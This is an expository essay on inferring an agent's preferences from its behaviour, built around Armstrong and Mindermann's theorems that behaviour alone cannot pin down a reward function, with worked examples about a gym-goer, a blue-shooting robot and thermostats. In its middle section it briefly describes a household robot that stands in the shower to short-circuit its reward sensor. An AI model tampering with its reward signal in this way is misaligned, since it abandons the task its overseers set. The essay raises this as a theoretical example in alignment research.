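# Interpretation in Inferring the Preferences of Complex Agents

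## What it takes to say what an agent wants

Preference inference tries to work out what an agent wants from its behavior or its internal workings. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Economists have inferred preferences from people's choices for decades. Computer scientists have done so since about 2000, mostly to build machines that act on human wishes nobody has managed to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they arrived at closely related mathematics from different starting points. Both traditions assume that people generally choose what serves their preferences, and reason backwards from the choices to the preferences.

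An observer must infer an agent's preferences from a record of its behaviour, and sometimes also from a description of the mechanism that produces it. This is easy for a machine programmed with an explicit goal, because the goal is labelled in the code. Human preferences have no such label, and two interpretations of the same person can imply opposite ways of treating her.

### Doing, being and wanting

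In a short note, *An algorithm with preferences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished between what an entity H does, what it is, and what it wants. What H *does* is its outputs, such as movements, words, or moves on a board. H *is* the algorithm that produces those outputs, which Armstrong writes al_H. What H *wants* is an interpretation of what H does, and possibly of what H is. From this, the interpreter constructs a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much H prefers them.

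As it stands, al_H is a "zero-variable" algorithm, which means it can run without anything being filled in. A "one-variable" algorithm, al_H(·), has an open slot for a goal u and becomes al_H(u) when the slot is filled. For example, a chess program might consist of a search routine, which looks several moves ahead, and a separate line that awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The routine is the one-variable algorithm and the line is u. If the signs in that line are swapped, the same routine plays to lose, with equal skill. If someone compiles the original program, scrambles the result and throws away the source, every move stays the same, but there is no longer a line that anyone could identify as the goal.

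To interpret H is to start from the scrambled kind of object and find a one-variable algorithm al_i(·) and a goal u_i such that

al_H = al_i(u_i).

The index i allows for several answers. Armstrong adds that knowing al_H(·), with its slot still open, helps an observer work out what H wants, while knowing only the finished product al_H(u) does not. With the open routine, the observer can try one goal after another in the slot, compare the results with H's actual behavior, and discard those that don't match. The observer can't do this with al_H(u), because nothing in it marks where the routine ends and the goal begins.

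### Models that start with the slot

Work on learning human values often skips this step by opening with a sentence such as "H is a boundedly rational agent that maximises u". Armstrong's example is the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a game between a human and a robot. Both players earn the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. This parameter is set at random at the start, and only the human sees it.

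In their small example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human were acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is an expert acting alone learns from this only that θ is above one half. If it started out thinking every θ equally likely, it then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she had made one of each, the robot would have put θ at one half and made 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 on her own turn to teach the robot that θ is close to one half.

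This is a real problem with a neat solution, but it concerns only which number fills the slot. The game is defined so that the slot exists and the human acts by consulting it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but she still knows the parameters of her reward function. More general statements of the task make a similar assumption. Joar Skalse, in a summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Alessandro Abate, describes the task as inferring a reward function from a policy "which has been computed from" that reward function. That description is true of the chess program with its source code intact, but applied to a person it is a substantial claim about how her behaviour comes about.

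### The blue-minimizing robot

Armstrong offered his distinction partly as a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a thought experiment by the essayist Scott Alexander. The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret, and its entire program is one repeated routine. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the scene that looked blue, and rolls on.

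Anyone watching the robot will conclude that it destroys blue things, and will start to guess why. They might suppose that a surgeon has stained cancer cells with blue dye, or that a security agency is fighting terrorists who wear blue uniforms. In ordinary surroundings, you can predict the robot's behaviour well by assuming that it destroys blue things.

Alexander then changes the surroundings. In a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram on every visit. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot shoots yellow things because they register as blue. It neither resists the lens nor corrects for it, because its program contains no instruction about lenses. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms and lenses makes no difference as long as the original code controls the laser.

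The robot runs the same program with the lens on or off, so al_H has not changed, but the robot's goal can be interpreted in two ways. An observer can say that the robot still wants to rid the world of blue and has become bad at it, or that it always wanted to shoot whenever it read blue and does so as reliably as ever. The first interpretation gives the robot an ambitious goal and a poor method of achieving it, while the second gives it a modest goal and a flawless method. Further observation will not distinguish them, because both predict the same shots.

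Alexander rejects both. He thinks the error began with the word "minimizing", because the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and adding exceptions for holograms and lenses to its supposed goal amounts to overfitting a curve. If anyone wanted less blue in the world, it was the security agency, whose purpose was lost when the robot was programmed. Armstrong returned to the case in *The blue minimising robot and model splintering* (2021) and imagined that the robot had instead learned its behaviour by trial and error in various scenarios, with a reward for blasting blue objects. It would then look like a maximiser of that goal, though a badly designed one.

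The two writers agree about every movement the robot makes. Alexander can describe it without mentioning goals because its program is short enough to read and see what the robot will do next, which nobody can do with a person.

### The terms of the problem

Armstrong's later paper with Sören Mindermann, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), puts these ideas into the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. The definitions below are mostly from that paper, and R replaces u as the symbol for the goal.

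A policy, π, specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those it never meets. The robot's policy is "fire if the camera registers enough blue, otherwise roll on". Armstrong and Mindermann use policies that give one action for each situation, while Rawat and Rust allow policies that assign probabilities to actions, as when a commuter takes the bridge on seven days in ten.

A reward function, R, represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. One candidate assigns −1 if the robot ignores a blue reading or fires without one, and 0 otherwise.

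A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. A very simple planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, but a planner that procrastinates is equally valid.

A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair for π when p(R) = π, and "interpretation" will mostly mean such a pair. The simple planner and the −1/0 reward function above are compatible with the robot's policy. So is a reward function that deducts a point for every blue object left in the world, if it is paired with a planner that treats the camera's input as fully reliable and shoots whenever the camera shows blue. The condition p(R) = π resembles Armstrong's equation for al_H but is weaker, since programs that work quite differently internally can have the same policy.

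Regret is the value lost, by a given reward function, through following one policy instead of the best one. Write V_R^π(s) for the total reward that π can expect to earn from situation s onwards, and V_R^max(s) for the most that any policy could earn. Then

Reg(π, R)(s) = V_R^max(s) − V_R^π(s).

If the robot is in the hologram room and R gives a reward of 1 for permanently getting rid of the blue image, the best policy is to destroy the projector, which earns 1. The robot earns 0, so its regret is 1. Under the −1/0 reward function, the same behavior in the same room has a regret of 0, so how badly an agent is doing depends on the interpretation.

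Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Any such method has to assume something about the planner. The usual choices, according to Skalse and Abate, are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and causal entropy maximisation, on which the agent also gains from keeping its choices varied. They add that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is much more complex than any of these. Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, is the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

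π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there, the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. If two routes home have values of 2 and 1, a traveller with σ = 1 takes the better route 73 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.1 she almost always takes it, and with σ = 10 she chooses nearly at random.

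The formula itself can be interpreted in more than one way. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the traveller never makes a mistake. When she takes the "worse" route, she has a reason that the observer cannot see, and σ measures the spread of these hidden reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe a person who follows the formula as "noisily expert", meaning that she usually chooses correctly but sometimes makes a mistake. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so even if we accept the formula, we cannot tell from the data whether the traveller made a mistake on a given day.

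The remaining term is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million ones in a row have a low K because one line of code can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million. The exact figure depends on the programming language. K gives a precise meaning to the claim that the robot is simple and a person is not, and to the proposal that an observer should prefer the simplest interpretation that fits.

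### Predicting an agent and satisfying it

People ascribe preferences to an agent to predict its behaviour or to satisfy it. For prediction, an ascribed goal or belief only has to yield good predictions. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses this example to explain what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

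Even prediction has limits, as Bellot and colleagues show with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows the AI's goal and has complete data on how each treatment affects the patients' blood pressure and the outcome that the AI maximises. A second drug then fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the earlier data, either of which the AI might have learned. With blood pressure fixed, treatment 1 has the better average outcome in one model (0.8 against 0.2), while treatment 0 has the better average outcome in the other (0.8 against 0.4). The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

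Suppose, though, that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, including what the agent would do about new drugs. The observer can then predict the agent's actions without inferring any preferences, because a long enough table of situations and actions would be sufficient. Armstrong and Mindermann start from this position. Their observer knows the policy π perfectly and can learn nothing more by watching, but this knowledge does not determine the reward function.

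That matters for anyone who wants to satisfy the agent. Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a plan for doing so in three steps: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better by those preferences. Someone who has watched a smoker buy a packet every morning can predict tomorrow's purchase without knowing whether to deliver the cigarettes or hide them, because that depends on whether the purchase expresses her preference or defeats it. The robot that shoots at blue things poses the same difficulty. A helper who thinks it hates blue should take off the lens and smash the projector, while one who thinks it is short-sighted and values each shot for its own sake should bring more blue things into the room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the helper should not simply adopt the agent's preferences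 as its own. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch the coffee, not come to want coffee itself.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) borrows two terms from economics for the models that suit these purposes. A "descriptive" model captures behaviour as it is, and a "normative" one specifies the best behaviour for some utility function. Economists often want both at once. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. They estimated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol would increase revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, the predictions about revenue and emissions could be checked against the results. The claim that most citizens would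 be better off could not be checked as directly, because it depends on the inferred preferences. Steinhardt and Evans observe a similar asymmetry in machine learning, which is good at predicting observable signals accurately but less useful for variables that cannot be observed.

Armstrong ends the note by claiming that interpretation is crucial "especially if" al_H is highly complex, but gives no argument for the "especially". Why should complexity make the choice of interpretation decisive, when p(R) = π has the same form for a toy robot and a person? Many pairs of planner and reward function satisfy that equation, including degenerate ones that attribute all of the behaviour to the planner or all of it to the reward function. What makes one interpretation better than another?

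## Why the same behaviour fits opposite preferences

Inferring an agent's preferences from its policy π means solving one equation, p(R) = π, for two unknowns, the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the equation does not restrict R, because for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. They call this a "No Free Lunch" theorem, after a family of results in computer science showing that no search or learning method succeeds without assumptions about the problem.

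To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. The definition of a planner allows this because a function may ignore its input. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. This excludes a few planners. For example, a planner that never has anyone get up before noon cannot explain the behaviour of someone who gets up early.

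### Ann and her gym

In an invented example, Ann pays for a gym membership. She exercises on evenings when she is rested and watches television when she is tired, and that is her entire policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example covers one rested evening and one tired evening, and neither affects the other.

Most people who know Ann would say that she wants to exercise but that tiredness stops her. Exercise might be worth 1.0 to her when she is rested and 0.6 when she is tired, while television is worth 0.2 in both cases. Her planner chooses the higher-value option when she is rested and the less strenuous one when she is tired. This is the intended interpretation, the one people would judge reasonable.

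Ann's brother thinks she prefers television when she is tired. On his account, television is worth 0.6 to her on a tired evening and exercise only 0.2, and she never makes a mistake. The membership fee does not show who is right, because she uses the gym on her rested evenings on either account.

These two interpretations at least involve some opinion about Ann. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three more that need nothing except π.

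The first uses the planner from the proof, which they call the indifferent planner and write p_π. It outputs π for every reward function, so they pair it with one that assigns 0 to everything. On this interpretation, Ann wants nothing and goes to the gym because her planner outputs that action on evenings when she is rested.

The second works like the −1/0 reward function for the blue-shooting robot. It pairs the greedy planner p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner therefore always picks π's action, so p_g(R_π) = π. Under this interpretation, Ann wants to take exactly the actions she takes, and she fully satisfies that preference.

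The third interpretation reverses both signs. The reward function −R_π gives −1 to each action Ann takes and 0 to the alternatives, and the anti-greedy planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest reward, which is again the action Ann takes. Under this interpretation, Ann always chooses the action she hates.

Reversing the signs works on any interpretation, including sensible ones. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p does with a reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

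(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R). On the intended interpretation of Ann's behaviour, she chooses wrongly on evenings when she is tired, losing 0.4 in reward. The negated interpretation has her disliking exercise, most of all when she is rested. Her planner then picks the worse option on rested evenings, losing 0.8, but correctly picks the less strenuous option when she is tired.

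| Interpretation | Rested: gym / TV | Tired: gym / TV | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 | Better option when rested, less effort when tired |
| Her brother's | 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 | Better option always |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ann's policy, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Lowest immediate reward |
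| Negated intended | −1.0 / −0.2 | −0.6 / −0.2 | Worse option when rested, less effort when tired |

All six rows produce the same two evenings.

Opposite preferences can fit the same act even when the agent is rational, so the negated row is more than a trick with minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he is about to win. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand. Alice acts rationally on either one, but she judges Bob's cards differently in each case.

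A reader of Armstrong's blog post on the theorem objected that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this one choice was enough to discard any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. That holds if we assume he does not systematically choose what he least wants, but the choice itself cannot establish that assumption. Armstrong replied, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, that ruling out a particular reward function is easy and takes a single piece of information, but many other wrong ones remain. The reader answered that a few ordinary assumptions of this kind would remove most of the harmful candidates. Armstrong agreed that they would remove many but doubted that they would leave only safe ones, and the two never settled the disagreement. Neither disputed that the assumptions have to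 come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

### What a helper would do with Ann's evenings

Suppose a helper takes charge of Ann's two evenings and maximises whichever reward function it has inferred. Under the intended one, it sends her to the gym both times. Under her brother's or the greedy one, it sends her to the gym when she is rested and leaves her on the sofa when she is tired. Under the anti-greedy one, it reverses her habits, and under the negated one, it keeps her at home both evenings. If it infers that Ann wants nothing, all choices score equally and it may make any of them.

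Regret measures how much reward she loses by following each plan if some other reward function is the right one. If the intended reward function is right, the best plan earns 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. The plan that follows from her brother's view earns 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, so its regret is 0.4. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Helper maximises | Rested / tired | Regret if intended R is right | Regret if her brother's R is right | Regret if negated R is right |
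|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended R | gym / gym | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Her brother's R | gym / TV | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Zero reward | anything | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Greedy R | gym / TV | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anti-greedy R | TV / gym | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Negated R | TV / TV | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The helper that takes Ann's preferences to be the opposite of what they are does as badly as any helper could. The one that believes she already chooses perfectly leaves her no worse off than she would be alone, but it never helps her, because it believes there is nothing to improve.

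### Half of the worst case

In every row with a definite plan, the regret under the intended reward function and the regret under its negation add up to 1.2. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem based on the same sum from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

Everitt and colleagues studied an agent whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If that reading is an error, the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes. But the reading for cakes could be the error, and the shower could be as good as it seems. Without further information, the robot can't tell which reading is wrong.

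Their proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Rewards in their setting run from 0 to 1, so the mirror image of R is 1 − R. For any fault that turns R into the readings the agent sees, another fault turns 1 − R into exactly the same readings, and the agent therefore behaves identically in both cases. Over t steps, a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn under R. The policy's regret is then M − G under R. Under the mirror image the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, and at least one of them must be half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives, in the notation used here,

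max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)(s).

Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible pairing of policy and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to irrational people by treating human behaviour as a corrupted version of the best policy. If there is no limit on the corruption, a helper that watches the behaviour knows no more about R than the robot in the shower does.

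A helper can sometimes limit its loss to exactly half. If Ann's helper considers only the intended reward function and its negation, it can toss a coin each evening and expect to lose 0.6 whichever is right. No other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states, where each candidate reward function values only one of them. The best an agent can do there is alternate between the states and lose half of the attainable value.

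The bound guarantees only that the helper's policy has at least half of the worst-case regret under some reward function. That reward function may be unlikely, or even one that no sane person would ascribe to Ann. If the intended interpretation is correct, a helper that acts on it has no regret. Half of the worst case may also be very little, if nothing the helper can do matters much. In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal", which is more than this theorem proves, although a helper that commits itself to one wrong reward function can have maximal regret, as the last row of the table illustrates.

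Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, because if every kind of fault is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. They then assumed that certain states are free of faults and that only a limited number of the others are faulty, and all of their positive results depend on these assumptions. The equivalent assumption for people would limit how badly, or in which situations, someone can fail to act on her preferences.

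### Ambiguities that more observation removes

Inverse reinforcement learning has always faced the problem that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and economists face it in their models of choice. Much of this ambiguity is mild. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that concerns only how rewards are written down from the ambiguity that comes from too little evidence.

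They call the first representational. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change which policy is best. If someone multiplied all of Ann's numbers by ten, her helper would make the same plans. For four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences, and a convention that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1 picks out the second.

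One environment may not reveal a preference, a problem Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y and choose, among equally short routes, one that passes through y. The observer can find out by moving the walls. The agent settles for y in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

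An observer who can design any environment needs very few experiments to infer an agent's preferences. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and do the same for the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The observer finds the state's value by adjusting the odds until the agent's choice flips. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. Observing the agent in a single environment is much less informative. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, the best single-maze method Amin and Singh tried had an error of more than 5.

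None of these experiments can rule out constant rewards, because any behaviour is consistent with valuing all states equally. Amin and Singh accept this and require only that a method identify the rewards of agents that do have preferences.

All of this assumes that the agent in the maze behaves optimally. Without that assumption, a detour to y might be a preference or a mistake, and the same uncertainty arises in a new maze. Armstrong and Mindermann add this as a third kind of unidentifiability, caused by irrationality, and maintain that observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove it. Their observer already knows all of π, which covers every maze the agent could face.

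Suppose Ann starts paying a friend to drag her to the gym on tired evenings. This refutes the numbers her brother began with, but he can keep his view by replying that she enjoys being dragged out by a friend and giving that a high reward. A reward function may assign any number to any action in any situation. Most people would find it more convincing that Ann is guarding against her own weakness. They would be relying on what they know about people in general, which Ann's policy alone does not show.

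Recent methods for learning from imperfect behaviour need someone to supply the information that the behaviour lacks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) collect behaviour from several people, none of whom need be close to optimal, and require a stated upper limit on how far each person falls short. Each person's limit rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps those that no limit rules out. If the people vary enough, the remaining reward functions can match those of an ideal demonstrator, even though none was observed.

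Which reward functions remain possible depends largely on the declared limit. On the scale of Ann's table, she falls short by a total of 0.4 if the intended interpretation is right, 0 if her brother's is right, and 0.8 if the negated one is right. A declared limit of 0.5 removes only the negated reward function. A limit of 0.3 also removes the intended one, leaving only her brother's. For their guarantees, Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude a correct reward function, but someone has to choose the limits before anyone knows which reward functions are correct.

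An observer may instead make an assumption about how the agent learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the agent is still improving and that its average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can then learn only which action the agent prefers in each state, because the agent need not reveal how it ranks the actions it stops taking. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

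Probabilities do not get around the problem either. A Bayesian observer would ask how likely Ann's policy is under each reward function, which means adding up over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this cannot be calculated until the observer supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Suppose the observer considers two planners, and assigns probability q to one that always gives in to tiredness and 1 − q to one that never makes mistakes. The intended reward function produces Ann's policy only with the first planner, so its likelihood is q. Her brother's produces it with either, so its likelihood is 1. An observer who initially thought the two reward functions equally likely would then give the intended one a probability of q/(1 + q), which is 47 per cent if q is 0.9 and 9 per cent if q is 0.1. This probability can never exceed 50 per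 cent, because a planner that always gives in to tiredness produces the same behaviour on Ann's tired evenings whatever she wants. Observing more evenings of the same behaviour would not change these figures.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's claim that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise connecting the two. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They call the connecting premise a normative assumption, and it must be about the planner or the reward function.

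Even a complete description of an agent may not settle what it prefers. Armstrong imagines an agent in a world with three buttons. Its whole algorithm is to start by pressing the first button repeatedly, then switch between the first and second each time an outside observer presses the third, until it shuts down. The agent may want to press the first button, with the observer's button acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with the observer releasing it from a tiresome obligation. Or the observer's button may change which of the two it enjoys. Another reader objected that the example is insoluble only because Armstrong left out the biology. They argued that if pressing the button damaged the agent's fitness, that would be a reason to call the change an injury. This may well be a sensible way to judge living creatures, but it assumes that an agent's real preferences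 are those of its undamaged state, and nobody could infer that from the agent's button-pressing alone.

### Why identical predictions are not the end of the matter

Scientists usually ignore the difference between theories that make identical predictions. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around in exact agreement with Einstein's equations. No experiment could favour one theory over the other, so the ratio between the probabilities someone initially gives them never changes. The ratio also never matters, because an engineer who believes in the angels will build the same satellites as one who does not.

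The competing interpretations of Ann are like the angels in that they all predict the same evenings, so no evening can change their relative probabilities. But the engineer only needs predictions, while Ann's helper needs to know which outcome to bring about. Her brother's theory and the intended one imply different actions for the helper every evening she is tired, and the negated one implies a different action from both whenever she is rested.

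Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that if the goal is only to copy a person's behaviour, the inferred rewards can be wrong as long as they help with the copying.

One reader of the angel post noticed an exception even in the physics case. Someone who cares about the welfare of angels might act differently if she believed they existed, even though she would never observe any difference. This exception arises only because she cares about something the predictions leave out. A helper is always in the same position, because it cares about what Ann wants and the predictions leave that out.

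Another reader of the same post, asked for preferences that predict the same behaviour but would lead to very different results, compared coffee with heroin. As with the smoker's cigarettes, a helper might conclude that a man who drinks coffee would rather not, but cannot wake up without it. The same man has never taken heroin. If he tried it, he would be happy and would act as though he wanted more, so a helper could equally conclude that he wants heroin now and is mistaken in not taking it. Both conclusions treat something he currently does as an error and infer a different "real" preference, and both fit everything he has ever done.

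## Why complexity makes the choice of interpretation decisive

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although infinitely many other rules produce the same first four numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this preference, known as Occam's razor, is also the usual way around a No Free Lunch theorem.

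A simplicity prior gives each interpretation a probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so an interpretation that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less likely.

There is good reason to expect the shortest explanation of an agent's behaviour to be the right interpretation, because goals are usually much shorter than the behaviour they explain. A chess program's scoring rule fits on one line, while a table of its move in every position would be too large for any computer to store. The explanation that the program wants to win and searches well therefore seems certain to be chosen over the explanation that it would make the same moves whatever it wanted.

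But the second interpretation does not need the table. An indifferent planner can use any method that outputs the right moves. The shortest may be to run its own copy of the search routine and the scoring line, and ignore whatever reward function it receives. The degenerate interpretation is then only a few bits longer than the sensible one, because of the wrapping.

### The simplicity theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with six basic operations, each of which takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language.

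| Operation | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R), with the greedy planner |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the negated pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π |

Chaining these operations can convert any interpretation of Ann into a degenerate one. The chain f₃, f₅, f₁ produces the interpretation on which she wants nothing: f₃ computes her policy, f₅ wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and f₁ attaches the zero reward function. The chain f₃, f₆, f₂ produces the greedy interpretation. Adding f₄, which negates any interpretation, to the end of that chain produces the anti-greedy one.

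Call these four conversions F₁ to F₄. A programming language is "c-reasonable" if none of them ever adds more than c bits:

K(F_i(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and every i.

To prove this, let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with π, and let m be its complexity. Applying F₁ gives (p_π, 0), whose complexity is at most m + c. Its complexity is also at least m, because (p_π, 0) is compatible with π. The indifferent interpretation is therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest one, and the same argument with F₂ and F₃ applies to the greedy and anti-greedy interpretations.

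For the negated interpretation, F₄ gives K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Negating twice restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c as well. The two complexities therefore differ by at most c for any pair (p, R).

The strength of this result depends on c. If c is 20 bits, the prior could favour either an interpretation or its negation by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million to one. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two it favours.

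The direction of an inferred preference can depend on how a program stores its objective. An engineer can program a heating controller to store the cost of fuel and minimise it, or to store the savings and maximise them. The two controllers behave identically. But if someone takes the stored number to be the reward function, the first controller appears to want to maximise fuel costs and to fail at every step. If that version is a few bits shorter, a simplicity prior will favour the absurd interpretation.

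### What grows with the agent

The theorem holds for every policy, including a thermostat's, so it does not explain why Armstrong says interpretation is crucial "especially if" the agent is complex. Explaining that requires a further claim about how complex the intended interpretation is.

The intended interpretation contains facts about where the agent goes wrong. The function B gives the regret of the agent's policy in each situation under its intended reward function. A short program can calculate B from p and R. The degenerate interpretations imply only trivial facts about bias, since regret is zero everywhere under the indifferent and greedy interpretations and 1 at every step under the anti-greedy one.

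For a person, B is not trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where irrelevant numbers influence a judgement. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. An interpretation of one of these people has to specify not only that anchoring exists, but how strongly it affects her and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must do the same for every other bias in every situation. People judge each other's mistakes so easily that they underestimate how much information this takes, just as walking seems simple to anyone who has not tried to program a robot to do it.

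A standard identity shows what matters here. The chain rule, as stated in *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026), gives

K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π),

up to a correction on the order of the logarithm of the total. K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that outputs B when it gets π for free. Since the intended pair yields both π and B, its complexity is at least about K(π) + K(B | π). A degenerate pair costs at most about K(π) plus a fixed overhead. The intended interpretation is therefore at a disadvantage if K(B | π) exceeds that overhead.

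Some invented numbers show how the disadvantage could grow. Suppose a degenerate interpretation has an overhead of 20 bits, and each fact about the agent's biases that its policy π does not determine takes 10 bits to specify. A thermostat's policy takes 100 bits, and there are three such facts about it: it misreads the room's temperature when the sun shines on the sensor, when someone opens the door, and while the radiators are cooling. A person's policy takes a billion bits, and there are 1,000 such facts about her.

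| | Policy | Degenerate interpretation | Intended interpretation | Prior odds against the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 100 | 120 | 130 | 2^10, about 1,000 to 1 |
| Person | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,020 | 1,000,010,000 | 2^9,980, about 10^3,004 to 1 |

The overhead is the same in both rows because wrapping a policy takes the same few instructions regardless of the policy's length. Only the number of bias facts increases. An observer could overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 with one well-chosen assumption about thermostats, but overcoming the odds in the second row requires nearly 10,000 bits of assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

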